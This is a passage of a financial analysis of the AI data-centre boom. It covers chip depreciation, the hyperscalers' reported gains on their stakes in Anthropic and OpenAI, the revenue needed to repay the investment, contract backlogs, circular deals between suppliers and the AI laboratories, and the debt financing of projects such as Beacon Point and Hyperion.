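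Rental prices are better evidence than utilisation because a busy chip may still earn too little. Cembalest compared hourly rates in November 2024 and December 2025. The H100, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the early boom, became 26% cheaper to rent from specialist AI cloud companies and 24% cheaper from Amazon. The five-year-old A100 still rented for $1.40 an hour from the specialists, down from $1.80, while the hyperscalers' average rate for it rose by 15%.

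Suppose a chip is always rented out and its rental price falls by 24% every year. It will earn about 70% of its six-year revenue in the first three years, but straight-line depreciation will have charged only half of its cost by then. Nvidia can therefore be right that the chips last six years, while Burry is right that depreciating them over six years overstates early profits. The calculation assumes that one year's price changes continue for six years, and a long shortage of computing power would slow the decline.

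Cembalest estimates that, as of the end of 2025, three-year lives would have added about $30 billion a year to depreciation at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which is uncomfortable but far from ruinous. The four companies plan to spend another $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald. If chips and networking make up the same share of that spending as Cembalest assumed for 2025, three-year lives would add another $40 billion a year for the 2026 purchases alone. That is about 8% of the four companies' operating profit at the third quarter's pace.

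Changing the assumed life of the equipment would not cost the companies any cash, but a shorter actual life would, because they would have to buy replacements sooner. If servers and networking made up 65% of the $1.1 trillion of spending that JPMorgan expects in 2027, as they did at Alphabet, replacing that one year's equipment would cost an average of about $120 billion a year if it lasted six years and $240 billion if it lasted three. The bank treats the build-out as growth, but if chips lasted only three years, much of the spending would soon go to replacing existing equipment.

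### Gains on stakes in AI laboratories

Depreciation affects when companies count their costs. The hyperscalers' reported profits in 2026 also included gains from stakes in other companies, rather than from running their own businesses. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Alphabet has stakes in both Anthropic and SpaceX.

When new investors buy into a private company at a higher price, an existing shareholder generally has to raise the reported value of its stake. Suppose a hyperscaler carries its stake in a laboratory at $8 billion and a new funding round makes the stake worth $20 billion. The hyperscaler reports a pre-tax gain of $12 billion, usually within "other income", which appears below operating profit. It receives no money from this gain unless it sells. If the price later falls, it reports a loss.

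These gains were very large in the first half of 2026. Amazon (2026) reported first-quarter net income of $30.3 billion, including $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic. Amazon (2026) reported second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion, including $53.4 billion of other income before tax, most of it again from Anthropic. Alphabet's second-quarter gain was $99 billion, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). The two companies' second-quarter gains came to $152 billion, more than the four companies' combined operating profit in the third quarter.

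Amazon's other income is stated before tax, so tax has to be deducted to see how much it added to profit growth. A pre-tax loss of $8.66 billion on Alphabet's stakes in the third quarter reduced its net income by $6.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026), which implies a tax rate of about 23%. At the same rate, Amazon would have earned about $21 billion in the second quarter without its other income, 17% more than a year earlier, whereas its reported profit more than tripled. Amazon's net income for the first nine months of 2026 doubled from $56.5 billion to $113.6 billion, and gains of this kind supplied roughly four-fifths of the increase.

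In the third quarter, the effect reversed at Alphabet. Its operating profit rose by 30%, but its net income fell by 24%, mostly because its stakes produced a loss after a gain a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Microsoft's net income rose by 32%, or by 18% without its investment in OpenAI, which produced a small gain after a $3.1 billion loss a year earlier.

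The gains were large enough to distort earnings figures for the whole American stock market. By 7 August, when most S&P 500 companies had reported, second-quarter earnings were up 50.4% on the previous year, according to J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *S&P 500 earnings* (2026). Its strategists credited steady demand and better execution, and did not separate out the gains. Three weeks later, Cembalest wrote that "an unusually high share" of the index's earnings came from unrealised gains on Anthropic and OpenAI.

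This problem weakens JPMorgan's first claim less than it weakens many headlines about profits. Operating cash flow and operating profit both exclude the gains, and operating profit has still grown strongly. The hyperscalers could sell the stakes to pay for data centres, but they would probably get the lowest price in an AI downturn, when they would most need the money.

### Cembalest's "metaverse moment"

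Cembalest called the "metaverse moment" the most immediate of the four risks in his January outlook. He thought that if profits never matched the $1.3 trillion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had spent since late 2022, investors might sell off technology stocks as they did that year, when the seven largest lost half their value.

He had little evidence about profits, because as far as he could tell only Microsoft disclosed its AI revenue. Surveys of customers gave conflicting results. An MIT study found that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI, while about three-quarters of executives in a Wharton survey reported a positive return. He trusted neither as a substitute for actual profit and spending data.

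Better data published since then count against a metaverse moment for the cloud businesses so far. In the third quarter, the operating profit of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, and Google Cloud's tripled to $11.1 billion. These profits are after depreciation, and most of the new data centres go to these divisions. Meta's virtual worlds never produced similar profits. However, part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling chips to outside customers, and those sales may be less steady than renting out computing power.

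Depreciation will make such results harder to repeat. AWS spent $51 billion on capex in the quarter, or about $200 billion a year. If its mix of equipment matches Alphabet's and it depreciates servers over Amazon's five years, a year of spending at that rate adds about $30 billion to annual depreciation. AWS must then earn that much more each year before depreciation to keep its operating profit from falling. So far its profit has grown, and was $6.4 billion higher in the quarter than a year earlier. But its capex doubled over that year, so the next increase in depreciation will be about twice as large as the last one.

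Meta comes closest to fitting the warning, which takes its name from Meta's earlier venture. Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose by 26% in the third quarter while costs rose by 68%, and its operating margin halved from 40% to 20%. The legal charges explain much of this, but without them costs still rose by about 36% and the margin fell to 35%. Meta has no large cloud business that rents computers to other companies, so its AI must pay for itself mainly through better advertising and new products. Its new AI model, Muse, isn't profitable yet. Meta told investors it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale".

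Cembalest reviewed his forecasts in September and counted this one among his successes, because the hyperscalers' shares had lagged the S&P 500 so far in 2026. The lag supports the part of his warning about investors, who had grown less willing to reward spending. It does not show that the profits failed to come, and in the same review he described the companies' growing cloud backlogs as evidence that AI was earning money. By then he was also worried about other companies' profits, because he thought that earnings growth across the market depended heavily on the four hyperscalers continuing to spend. Their capex and research spending had reached $870 billion over twelve months, up from $460 billion in 2024.

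## Whether AI revenue can repay the investment

Data centres are a good investment in their own right only if customers pay enough for AI to cover the running costs, return the money spent on buildings and chips, and reward investors for the risk. In November 2025, Hamid's team estimated that a 10% return would require about $650 billion a year in revenue.

### The $650 billion requirement

According to 3DTested's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*, JPMorgan's strategists wrote that a 10% return on "our modeled AI investments through 2030" would take "~$650 billion of annual revenue into perpetuity". They compared this to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user, or $180 a month from every Netflix subscriber. The iPhone comparison implies about 1.56 billion users and only conveys scale, because companies and governments would pay much of the bill.

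Two months later, J.P. Morgan Asset Management repeated the $650 billion figure as the revenue needed for a 10% return on "current AI investments". That wording makes the target sound more urgent than it was, because the figure covered everything the strategists expected the industry to build by 2030, most of which did not exist yet. Asset Management thought the target might be feasible but called it "a high bar".

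The quoted sentence doesn't give a profit margin or a lifetime for the equipment, but simple arithmetic suggests both. A 10% return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion a year. Revenue of $650 billion would leave $140 billion for electricity, staff and repairs, so the data centres would have to keep 78% of their revenue after running costs. The $510 billion also doesn't include repayment of the original $5.1 trillion, which would be acceptable only if the assets lasted forever, and chips have a limited life.

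If the assets wear out after *n* years, the yearly payment must also return the original investment. The revenue required each year is then:

investment × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻ⁿ) ÷ margin

The margin is the share of revenue left after running costs but before paying for buildings and equipment. The table applies this formula to $5.1 trillion. Where equipment and buildings have different useful lives, the assumed equipment share is 65% of the cost, as in Alphabet's recent spending.

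| How long the assets last | 78% margin | 60% margin | 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | $0.65 trillion | $0.85 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 20 years | $0.8 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Equipment 6 years, buildings 20 years | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| Equipment 3 years, buildings 20 years | $2.0 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $3.9 trillion |

Six years is close to what most hyperscalers assume for their servers, and it nearly doubles JPMorgan's figure even at the same high margin.

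The margin to use depends on whose revenue is measured. A cloud company that rents out computers might keep 60% or 78% of the rent after running costs. But many people and businesses buy AI from a laboratory such as Anthropic, which pays the cloud company out of its own revenue. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or $48 of every $100 its customers paid. If the cloud company keeps 78% of that $48, only about $38 goes towards repaying the data centre. The 40% column is therefore the closest for AI sold in this way, and final customers would have to pay about $2.4 trillion a year.

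That is probably too strict for the industry as a whole. Laboratories' other costs should shrink relative to sales as they grow, and a replacement chip may do the same work for less money. Some data centres will repay their owners by improving existing products, such as Meta's advertising, without producing separate AI revenue. On the other hand, if the revenue arrives two years late, the amount required each year rises by 21% at a 10% return.

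The annual revenue required has also grown with the spending plans. At the same ratio of revenue to investment, June's $5.5 trillion total would require about $700 billion a year, and the November 2026 forecast of $7 trillion would require about $890 billion.

Whether the world could pay such sums depends on how much work AI takes over. UBS's *Can AI power the market even higher?* estimates potential revenue from end users at $1.5 trillion a year. The bank's strategists assumed that labour accounts for about half of a $117 trillion world economy, that AI could automate a third of tasks, and that its vendors would keep a tenth of the value. Those rounded inputs multiply to $1.95 trillion, so UBS must have used lower figures somewhere or made a further deduction. Either result would meet JPMorgan's version of the requirement but fall short of $2.4 trillion. The estimate also depends heavily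 on the vendors' share, which is a guess. If competition pushed that share down to 5%, the potential revenue would halve.

### What customers pay now

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic are the two largest independent sellers of AI, and their results are the clearest evidence of what customers will pay. Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it filed before its November 2026 public offering. OpenAI has not published accounts, but journalists obtained the figures it gave investors, and Dina (2026) collects them in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

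| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | About $3.4 billion (implied) | $1.4 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | −109% | 15% |

The laboratories' combined annualized revenue was about $108 billion, more than five times as much as a year earlier and about a sixth of JPMorgan's $650 billion.

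Comparing current sales with the full $650 billion is unfair to the industry, though, because most of the data centres are still only planned. UBS's June estimate implies AI capex of about $1.3 trillion in 2025 and 2026 combined. Repaying that would take about $170 billion of revenue a year on JPMorgan's generous assumptions, or about $620 billion if equipment lasts six years and the margin is 40%. The laboratories' $108 billion is not far below the first figure but far below the second. However, it leaves out the AI products that Microsoft and Google sell under their own names, and many of the data centres begun in 2026 have yet to open.

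Revenue growth matters more than the current level of revenue. Sales at both laboratories rose by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters. If sales kept growing at that rate, they would reach $650 billion a year before the end of 2027. At 15% a quarter, or 75% a year, they would reach $650 billion in late 2029 and $2.4 trillion not until 2032. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company told investors to expect further slowing.

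Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, the business was profitable. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge for the increased value of its convertible notes.

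OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion is harder to dismiss. The company spent about $21 billion to earn $10 billion, and the adjusted figure leaves out another $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, but revenue still covered less than half of OpenAI's costs, and investors had to supply the rest.

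The combined $108 billion in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic mixes two definitions. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the sale in its revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Investors had adjusted OpenAI's annualised revenue upwards to about $70 billion to make it comparable, so the company's figure of nearly $50 billion shocked them in October. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) records that CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% and Oracle's by 6% on the day the figure was reported. The lower figure did not mean that OpenAI had lost $20 billion of business.

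### One dollar, two companies' revenue

Adding the AI labs' sales to the growth in cloud revenue would count much of the money twice. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100 for help with its documents, and Anthropic pays Amazon $48 of that for computing. The two companies report a total of $148 in revenue, but the law firm paid only $100.

One can measure demand by what final customers pay or by what data-centre owners receive, but not by adding the two. Customers' payments include some money that never reaches a data centre, which the 40% column in the first table allows for. Data-centre owners' receipts include money from investors as well as customers. For example, if OpenAI collects $10 billion and spends $21 billion, some of the cloud revenue it generates comes from investors' capital.

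JPMorgan's strategists calculate in Chase's *Rates, war and AI* (2026) that cloud revenue at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft was 51% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth includes rising payments from the AI laboratories. Anthropic alone spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Cloud revenue also includes ordinary services, such as storage and databases, that companies would buy without AI.

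### What the backlog proves

JPMorgan's strategists put more weight on backlog, the amount customers have contracted to pay for services not yet delivered. At the same three companies, backlog rose by more than 150% in the year to the second quarter, while capex rose by 94%. The strategists concluded that demand was growing faster than spending and that the companies were building for real customers rather than "speculative future demand". Gupta and Roberts put the backlog at nearly $1.7 trillion.

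Chase's chart note calls the measure "Remaining Purchase Obligations", but the accounting term is remaining performance obligations. A purchase obligation is the opposite, money that a company owes its suppliers. Performance obligations can include services that customers have already paid for. CoreWeave's totaled $132.3 billion at the end of September, including $10 billion of revenue collected or billed in advance, according to *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* by the market newsletter writer Sean (2026).

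The comparison between backlog growth and capex growth is weaker than it looks, because backlog can grow faster simply because contracts get longer. Capex is what a company spends in one period, while backlog adds up contracts that may run for many years. A customer that rents $10 billion of computing a year adds $10 billion to the backlog if it signs for one year and $50 billion if it signs for five, even if it intends to use the same amount of computing each year. Longer contracts don't raise annual revenue in this way, and cloud revenue was growing only about half as fast as capex.

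A signed contract commits a customer, often with penalties for cancelling, but it does not guarantee that the customer will have the money to pay. The cloud company must also build the data centre before it can collect payment, so a large backlog means large future costs as well as large future sales.

Much of the backlog depends on the same two laboratories. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) draws on a small market-data site's list of signed contracts for AI computing. OpenAI accounts for $730 billion of the total and Anthropic for $672 billion. These face values include the upper limits of some contracts, so the laboratories may spend less.

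The list also covers suppliers outside Chase's comparison, notably Oracle, whose contracts on it are worth about $300 billion and come entirely from OpenAI. For Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, one can add up the main commitments:

| Supplier | Laboratory | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $250 billion |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion |
| Amazon | OpenAI and Anthropic | $248 billion |
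| Alphabet | Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion |
| All three | | About $664 billion |

That is roughly two-fifths of the $1.7 trillion backlog. The comparison is imprecise because the contract figures come from November lists, the backlog figure is from August, and the suppliers have already delivered some of the computing. Still, the other three-fifths comes from other customers, and JPMorgan's case would be much weaker without that business.

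Anthropic's commitments are better documented than OpenAI's. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. AIStockWire adds that Anthropic can leave these contracts if a supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts.

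Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in June Anthropic's customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, or 4% of what Anthropic must pay the three cloud companies. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. So the cloud companies have firm contracts with a customer whose own income is mostly not under contract. If businesses stopped buying from Anthropic, the cloud companies' backlog would look unchanged until Anthropic had trouble paying.

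By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year and $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The first year's payments slightly exceed its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Payments then average about $116 billion a year through 2030. To keep computing at 48% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $240 billion in annual revenue, three and a half times its current rate.

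Investors expect more than that. PitchBook (2026) estimates that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The company also has time to adjust. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its November share sale was priced to raise about $68.5 billion more. This money would cover about the first two and a quarter years of commitments if they fell due evenly after the first year and revenue from customers covered all other costs.

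### A circular deal, step by step

Google is both a supplier to Anthropic and one of its owners, which makes their relationship a good example of circular financing.

1. Google buys shares in Anthropic. By November 2026 its stake was worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer AMD also agreed to put a combined $26 billion into the November share sale.
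2. Anthropic promises to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's computing. If it spends less than the minimum, "we must pay Google the difference", in the words from the prospectus that Dina (2026) uses as the title of an article.
3. Google adds the contract to its backlog and builds or leases data centres to fulfil it.
4. As Google delivers the computing, Anthropic pays and Google records cloud revenue. Anthropic may use money from customers, from Google or from other investors.
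5. If the extra computing helps Anthropic grow, its shares become more valuable, and Google also gains as a shareholder.

Suppose Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic, which spends the money on Google's computing. Google gets its cash back, less the cost of providing the service, and also has $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of reported cloud revenue. Anthropic's payment raises Google's operating cash flow, but the share purchase does not reduce it, because accountants classify the purchase as an investment. Free cash flow also excludes the purchase. Circular deals can therefore inflate the measure of profitability on which JPMorgan's case relies.

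Critics, including Zitron (2026) in *The AI Demand Bubble*, argue that suppliers are in effect paying for their own sales, and that the resulting revenue and backlog then justify more construction. The arrangement also concentrates risk. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose both a large customer and the value of its Anthropic shares, and would still own the data centres.

The usual reply is that customers outside the circle are paying, and for Anthropic this is largely true. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, after computing costs. It had 11,900 business customers each worth more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. The suppliers' $26 billion investment could not have produced most of Anthropic's sales, because it is less than five months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It is also only about a fifth of Anthropic's minimum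 commitment to Google alone. Some of Anthropic's customers are presumably start-ups spending venture capital, so not all of its revenue comes from profitable businesses.

The reply is weaker for OpenAI, which Microsoft partly owns. Its sales are real too, but it needed more money from investors than from customers to cover its third-quarter costs. A drop in investor enthusiasm would quickly reduce what OpenAI could spend on computing, even if its customers stayed.

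Owning shares does not necessarily give the suppliers control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mostly by "strategic business partners." The suppliers could still influence Anthropic through the contracts, since it needs computing power to run its models.

### Scarce computing and uneven adoption

Anthropic's spending is some of the best evidence that computing is scarce. It bought $5 billion of computing under short-term agreements in the third quarter, although it said this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A company would be unlikely to pay the higher price if data centres had plenty of unused capacity. Gupta and Roberts expect cloud companies to charge more as older contracts expire. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reported in January that only about 20 of the world's 125 gigawatts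 of data-centre capacity could handle AI work.

But a shortage of computing capacity in 2026 is weak evidence of one in 2030. If the industry adds the 122 gigawatts that JPMorgan forecast in November 2025, capacity suitable for AI will be about seven times Asset Management's figure. Hamid's team said their "biggest fear" was a repeat of the telecoms boom, when revenue failed to grow fast enough to justify continued investment. They warned that an unexpected technical breakthrough could leave the industry with too much capacity. Laboratories also use scarce computing to develop new models, which customers may not buy.

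AI companies are already cutting prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI cut its prices aggressively. The effect on Anthropic was modest, since its revenue grew by 47% and would have grown by about 51% without the cuts. Lower prices may even increase total spending if customers use much more AI. They are a problem when computing costs do not fall as quickly, and Anthropic's adjusted margin shrank from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, largely because of the expensive short-term capacity.

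Business adoption of AI is growing fast from a low base. At the start of 2026, 55% of American adults used generative AI every week, but only 17% of American firms reported using AI, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. About 60% of firms expected to expand their AI budgets significantly. The J.P. Morgan team did not know whether this would be new money or money taken from other technology, which matters a lot to companies such as Microsoft that sell both. Later sales suggest that businesses did spend more on AI. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter and grew to more than half of its revenue.

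Consumers look less likely to close the gap soon. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and that by August they were bringing in $1 billion a year. That is 2% of the company's annualised revenue at the end of September.

Large firms spend roughly $1,000 to $3,500 a year on software for each employee. At the top of that range, $650 billion equals the software budget for 186 million workers. Businesses will spend that much more only if AI makes their workers considerably more productive. JPMorgan expected productivity to rise by 30% in affected sectors, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *JPMorgan Says This Is Where You Should Be Investing in AI* (2025). A worker whose output is worth $100,000 a year would then produce an extra $30,000. If AI vendors kept a tenth of that, as UBS assumed, they would earn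 $3,000 a year per worker. They would need about 217 million such workers to reach $650 billion, and 800 million to reach $2.4 trillion.

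## Where the money is to come from

Customers pay for computing over many years, but a company must pay for a data centre before the centre earns anything. In June 2026, Hamid's team set out who would supply the $5.5 trillion, 金融界 reports. The Star's *Data-centre boom to dip into every debt market* describes a similar plan the team made the previous November.

| Source of money | November 2025 plan | June 2026 plan |
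|---|---|---|
| High-grade debt | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Leveraged finance | $150 billion | $350 billion |
| Structured products | Up to $200 billion | $300 billion |
| Alternative capital | $1.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Internal cash | About $1.85 trillion (implied, with any new equity) | $1 trillion |
| New equity | Not separate | $400 billion |
| Total | $5.1 trillion | $5.5 trillion |

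Structured products are securities that pay investors from a pool of loans or leases. Alternative capital is mainly private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers. The implied figure for November is the total minus the other sources.

The June amounts add up to $5.55 trillion rather than $5.5 trillion, probably because of rounding. The strategists seem to have calculated alternative capital by subtracting the other five sources, which total $4.15 trillion, from $5.5 trillion, leaving $1.35 trillion. With that figure, everything except internal cash and new equity comes to $4.1 trillion, the same as the bank's debt forecast, so the strategists must have counted all the alternative capital as debt.

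The $1.4 trillion is the funding still missing, and is a poor measure of how much private lenders want to lend. In November, the strategists called it a funding gap that private credit and governments could help to fill. They thought government support would be more likely if AI became a greater concern for national defence, according to *AI Infrastructure Demands $650 Billion in Annual Revenue for Viable Returns*.

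Between the two plans, projected spending rose by $0.4 trillion, but projected borrowing rose by about $0.85 trillion because the strategists also cut the amount they expected companies to fund from their own money. Projected leveraged finance more than doubled, to an average of $70 billion a year. For comparison, data-centre developers and neoclouds (specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave) had sold $37 billion of bonds below investment grade for American data centres by late October 2026, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026).

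Estrada writes that alternative channels "will remain relatively small", although the $1.4 trillion forecast for them to 2030 is a quarter of the total. She may be referring only to 2026, because her remark comes directly after forecasts for that year: $150 billion of hyperscaler bonds in the United States, the equivalent of $100 billion abroad, and $170 billion from data-centre and chip companies outside the core high-grade market. Both statements can be true if private lenders provide little in 2026 and much more later, perhaps close to $350 billion a year. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, estimates private credit's total contribution at only about $200 billion, and its author warns that the market is hard to measure.

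### How borrowed money reaches a data centre

A hyperscaler's simplest option is to issue a corporate bond. The whole company owes the money, so lenders get paid even if a particular data centre fails. J.P. Morgan notes that the company is free to spend the proceeds on buildings, chips or power equipment.

A small developer has no such income to offer lenders. It usually borrows through a separate company set up for each project. A construction loan, like the two that JPMorgan arranged in Abilene, pays for the work in stages, and the developer normally replaces it with longer-term debt once the building is open. If many construction loans fall due together, some developers may be unable to refinance. The researcher Advait Arun had warned of this "maturity wall", but by the summer of 2026 he thought the danger had lessened because developers were selling long-term bonds instead, according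 to PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026). Construction lenders were becoming more selective, however. Coen (2026), in *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective*, points to local opposition and to doubts about treating data centres as a distinct kind of asset.

The longer-term debt usually depends on a lease, so lenders look mainly at whether the tenant can pay the rent and less at the developer's finances. This is a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no public credit rating. As Van Nieuwerburgh explains, they often get their computing through a hyperscaler, whose rating makes the project financeable. By August, JPMorgan's strategists had counted six completed investment-grade project deals and identified seven more, four of which they expected to finance data centres for Oracle and OpenAI, 金融界 reports.

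Owners and lenders can then pool rents or mortgages from several data centres and sell bonds repaid from the pool. This securitisation gives the original lender its money back to lend again, but also less reason to check the borrower carefully. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early work by Gete and Mercader, who argue that lenders are starting to make data-centre mortgages intending to sell them.

Private credit can replace banks or bond investors at almost any of these stages. In a forecast that Van Nieuwerburgh quotes, Morgan Stanley expected it to supply about 70% of the debt for the build-out between 2025 and 2028. In JPMorgan's June plan, alternative capital supplies a third of the debt and the high-grade market supplies half. Morgan Stanley also expected debt to cover about 40% of total spending, while JPMorgan expected about 75%.

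### Beacon Point

Hut 8's Beacon Point project in Texas shows how a company can use a lease to back a bond. Hut 8 mined cryptocurrency before it turned to AI data centres.

1. In May 2026, Hut 8 signed a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). It did not name the tenant, but said that the company had a very high credit rating, AA- or better.
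2. In June, a subsidiary sold $4.25 billion of bonds due in 2042, at an interest rate of 6.129%. Moody's rated them Baa2, one step above the lowest investment grade.
3. The subsidiary uses the money to build six data halls with 352 megawatts of computing capacity, and a substation. Hut 8 (2026) adds that some of it goes into reserves for debt payments.
4. The tenant moves in and pays rent. Under a "triple-net" lease, it also pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance.
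5. The rent repays the whole debt by 2042, so the project never has to refinance.

J.P. Morgan's loan-to-cost ratio of 95% implies a total cost of about $4.5 billion, or $12.7 million per megawatt, which is too little to include AI chips. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Hut 8, says the record 95% was for the company's earlier River Bend bonds, worth $3.25 billion. Both deals may have reached 95%.

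The rent looks sufficient to repay the bonds. If the tenant takes up three five-year extensions, the lease will be worth $25.1 billion over 30 years. That total and the one for the initial 15 years fit a rent that starts at about $527 million a year and rises by 3% annually. Repaying the bonds in equal instalments over 15 years would take about $441 million a year, so the first year's rent would exceed the payment by about a fifth.

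The lenders' main risks are that the building opens late or that the tenant stops paying. The debt is "non-recourse", so the lenders have no claim on Hut 8's other assets. Yet the bonds are investment grade, so they belong in the high-grade row of JPMorgan's plan. Hyperscalers will therefore not owe all of the $2.1 trillion in that row.

### How much of the cost the owner pays

Estrada reports that loan-to-cost ratios averaged more than 85% in June and sometimes exceeded 90%. At 85%, lenders provide $1.275 billion of the cost of a $1.5 billion, 100-megawatt building, and the owner provides $225 million. If the building loses 15% of its value, the owner's stake is worth nothing, and lenders bear any further loss. At 95%, the owner provides only $75 million and would lose all of it if the building's value fell by 5%.

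A fall in a building's value does not by itself cause a default. Lenders may hardly notice it while a financially sound tenant keeps paying. They find out what the building is worth when the tenant leaves or the owner has to refinance, and an owner with no equity left has little reason to put in more money.

Debt can fund 85% of the cost of projects but only 75% of the whole build-out because companies pay for some things entirely in cash. If lenders provided 85% of the cost of $4.8 trillion of projects, and companies paid cash for the other $0.7 trillion, total debt would be about $4.1 trillion, or about three-quarters of the $5.5 trillion.

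But that would mean financing almost nine-tenths of the build-out like a leased building, even though most of the cost is chips. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that outside lenders mostly finance buildings and power, while hyperscalers spend much of their own money on computing equipment. If the building accounts for $15 million of the $42 million cost per megawatt, an 85% loan on it covers only 30% of the total. To borrow 75% of the total, companies would also have to borrow nearly 70% of the cost of everything else. JPMorgan's June plan therefore depended on heavy borrowing for chips, through either corporate bonds or loans secured on the chips themselves.

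Estrada gives "perceived value creation" as one reason for the high ratios. In some cases, an investment of $15 million per megawatt raises the total value of a company's shares by $25 million. If lenders could count on the project being worth $25 million, a loan of $12.75 million would be fairly cautious, at about half the project's value.

Beacon Point's rent shows how investors might arrive at such a figure. At $25 million per megawatt, the data centre would be worth $8.8 billion. That is a reasonable price for a buyer who wants a 9% annual return and expects the rent to rise 3% a year for ever. But the rent in the signed lease accounts for only about $14 million of the $25 million per megawatt, slightly more than the cost of the building. The other $11 million is rent from after the first 15 years, which nobody has agreed to pay.

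Even if the market's valuation is right, the gain belongs to the developer's shareholders. Project lenders can take over the building and the lease, but they can't seize a rise in the share price. The developer could sell new shares and put the money into the project, but the share price would probably have fallen by the time lenders needed that help.

### Hyperion and the debt outside Meta's accounts

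A hyperscaler can also have a separate company borrow on its behalf. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta did this for Hyperion, a campus of about 2 gigawatts costing around $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025, their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, or roughly 90% of the cost.

Meta will rent the campus from 2029 under up to five four-year leases, and can leave at the end of any of them. Lenders would not finance debt that runs to 2049 on a four-year lease alone, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves and the campus sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and the campus sold for $14 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion. MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?* reports that the guarantee covers the first 16 years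 of operations.

Under American accounting rules, Meta does not yet record the future rent or the guarantee as a liability, although it will eventually have to pay one or the other. In return, Meta bears a higher interest cost through its rent. The joint venture's bonds yield 6.58%, probably at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, and the difference adds over $5 billion of interest over their life.

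The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's guide, *Financing the Data Center Boom*, gives the usual motive for such structures, which is to keep a hyperscaler's leverage ratios down and protect the measures its credit rating depends on. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the share price matters too, because investors value Meta more like a software company than an owner of infrastructure.

Like Meta, other hyperscalers have large commitments outside their balance sheets. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers had $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets.

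### Is the borrowing a choice?

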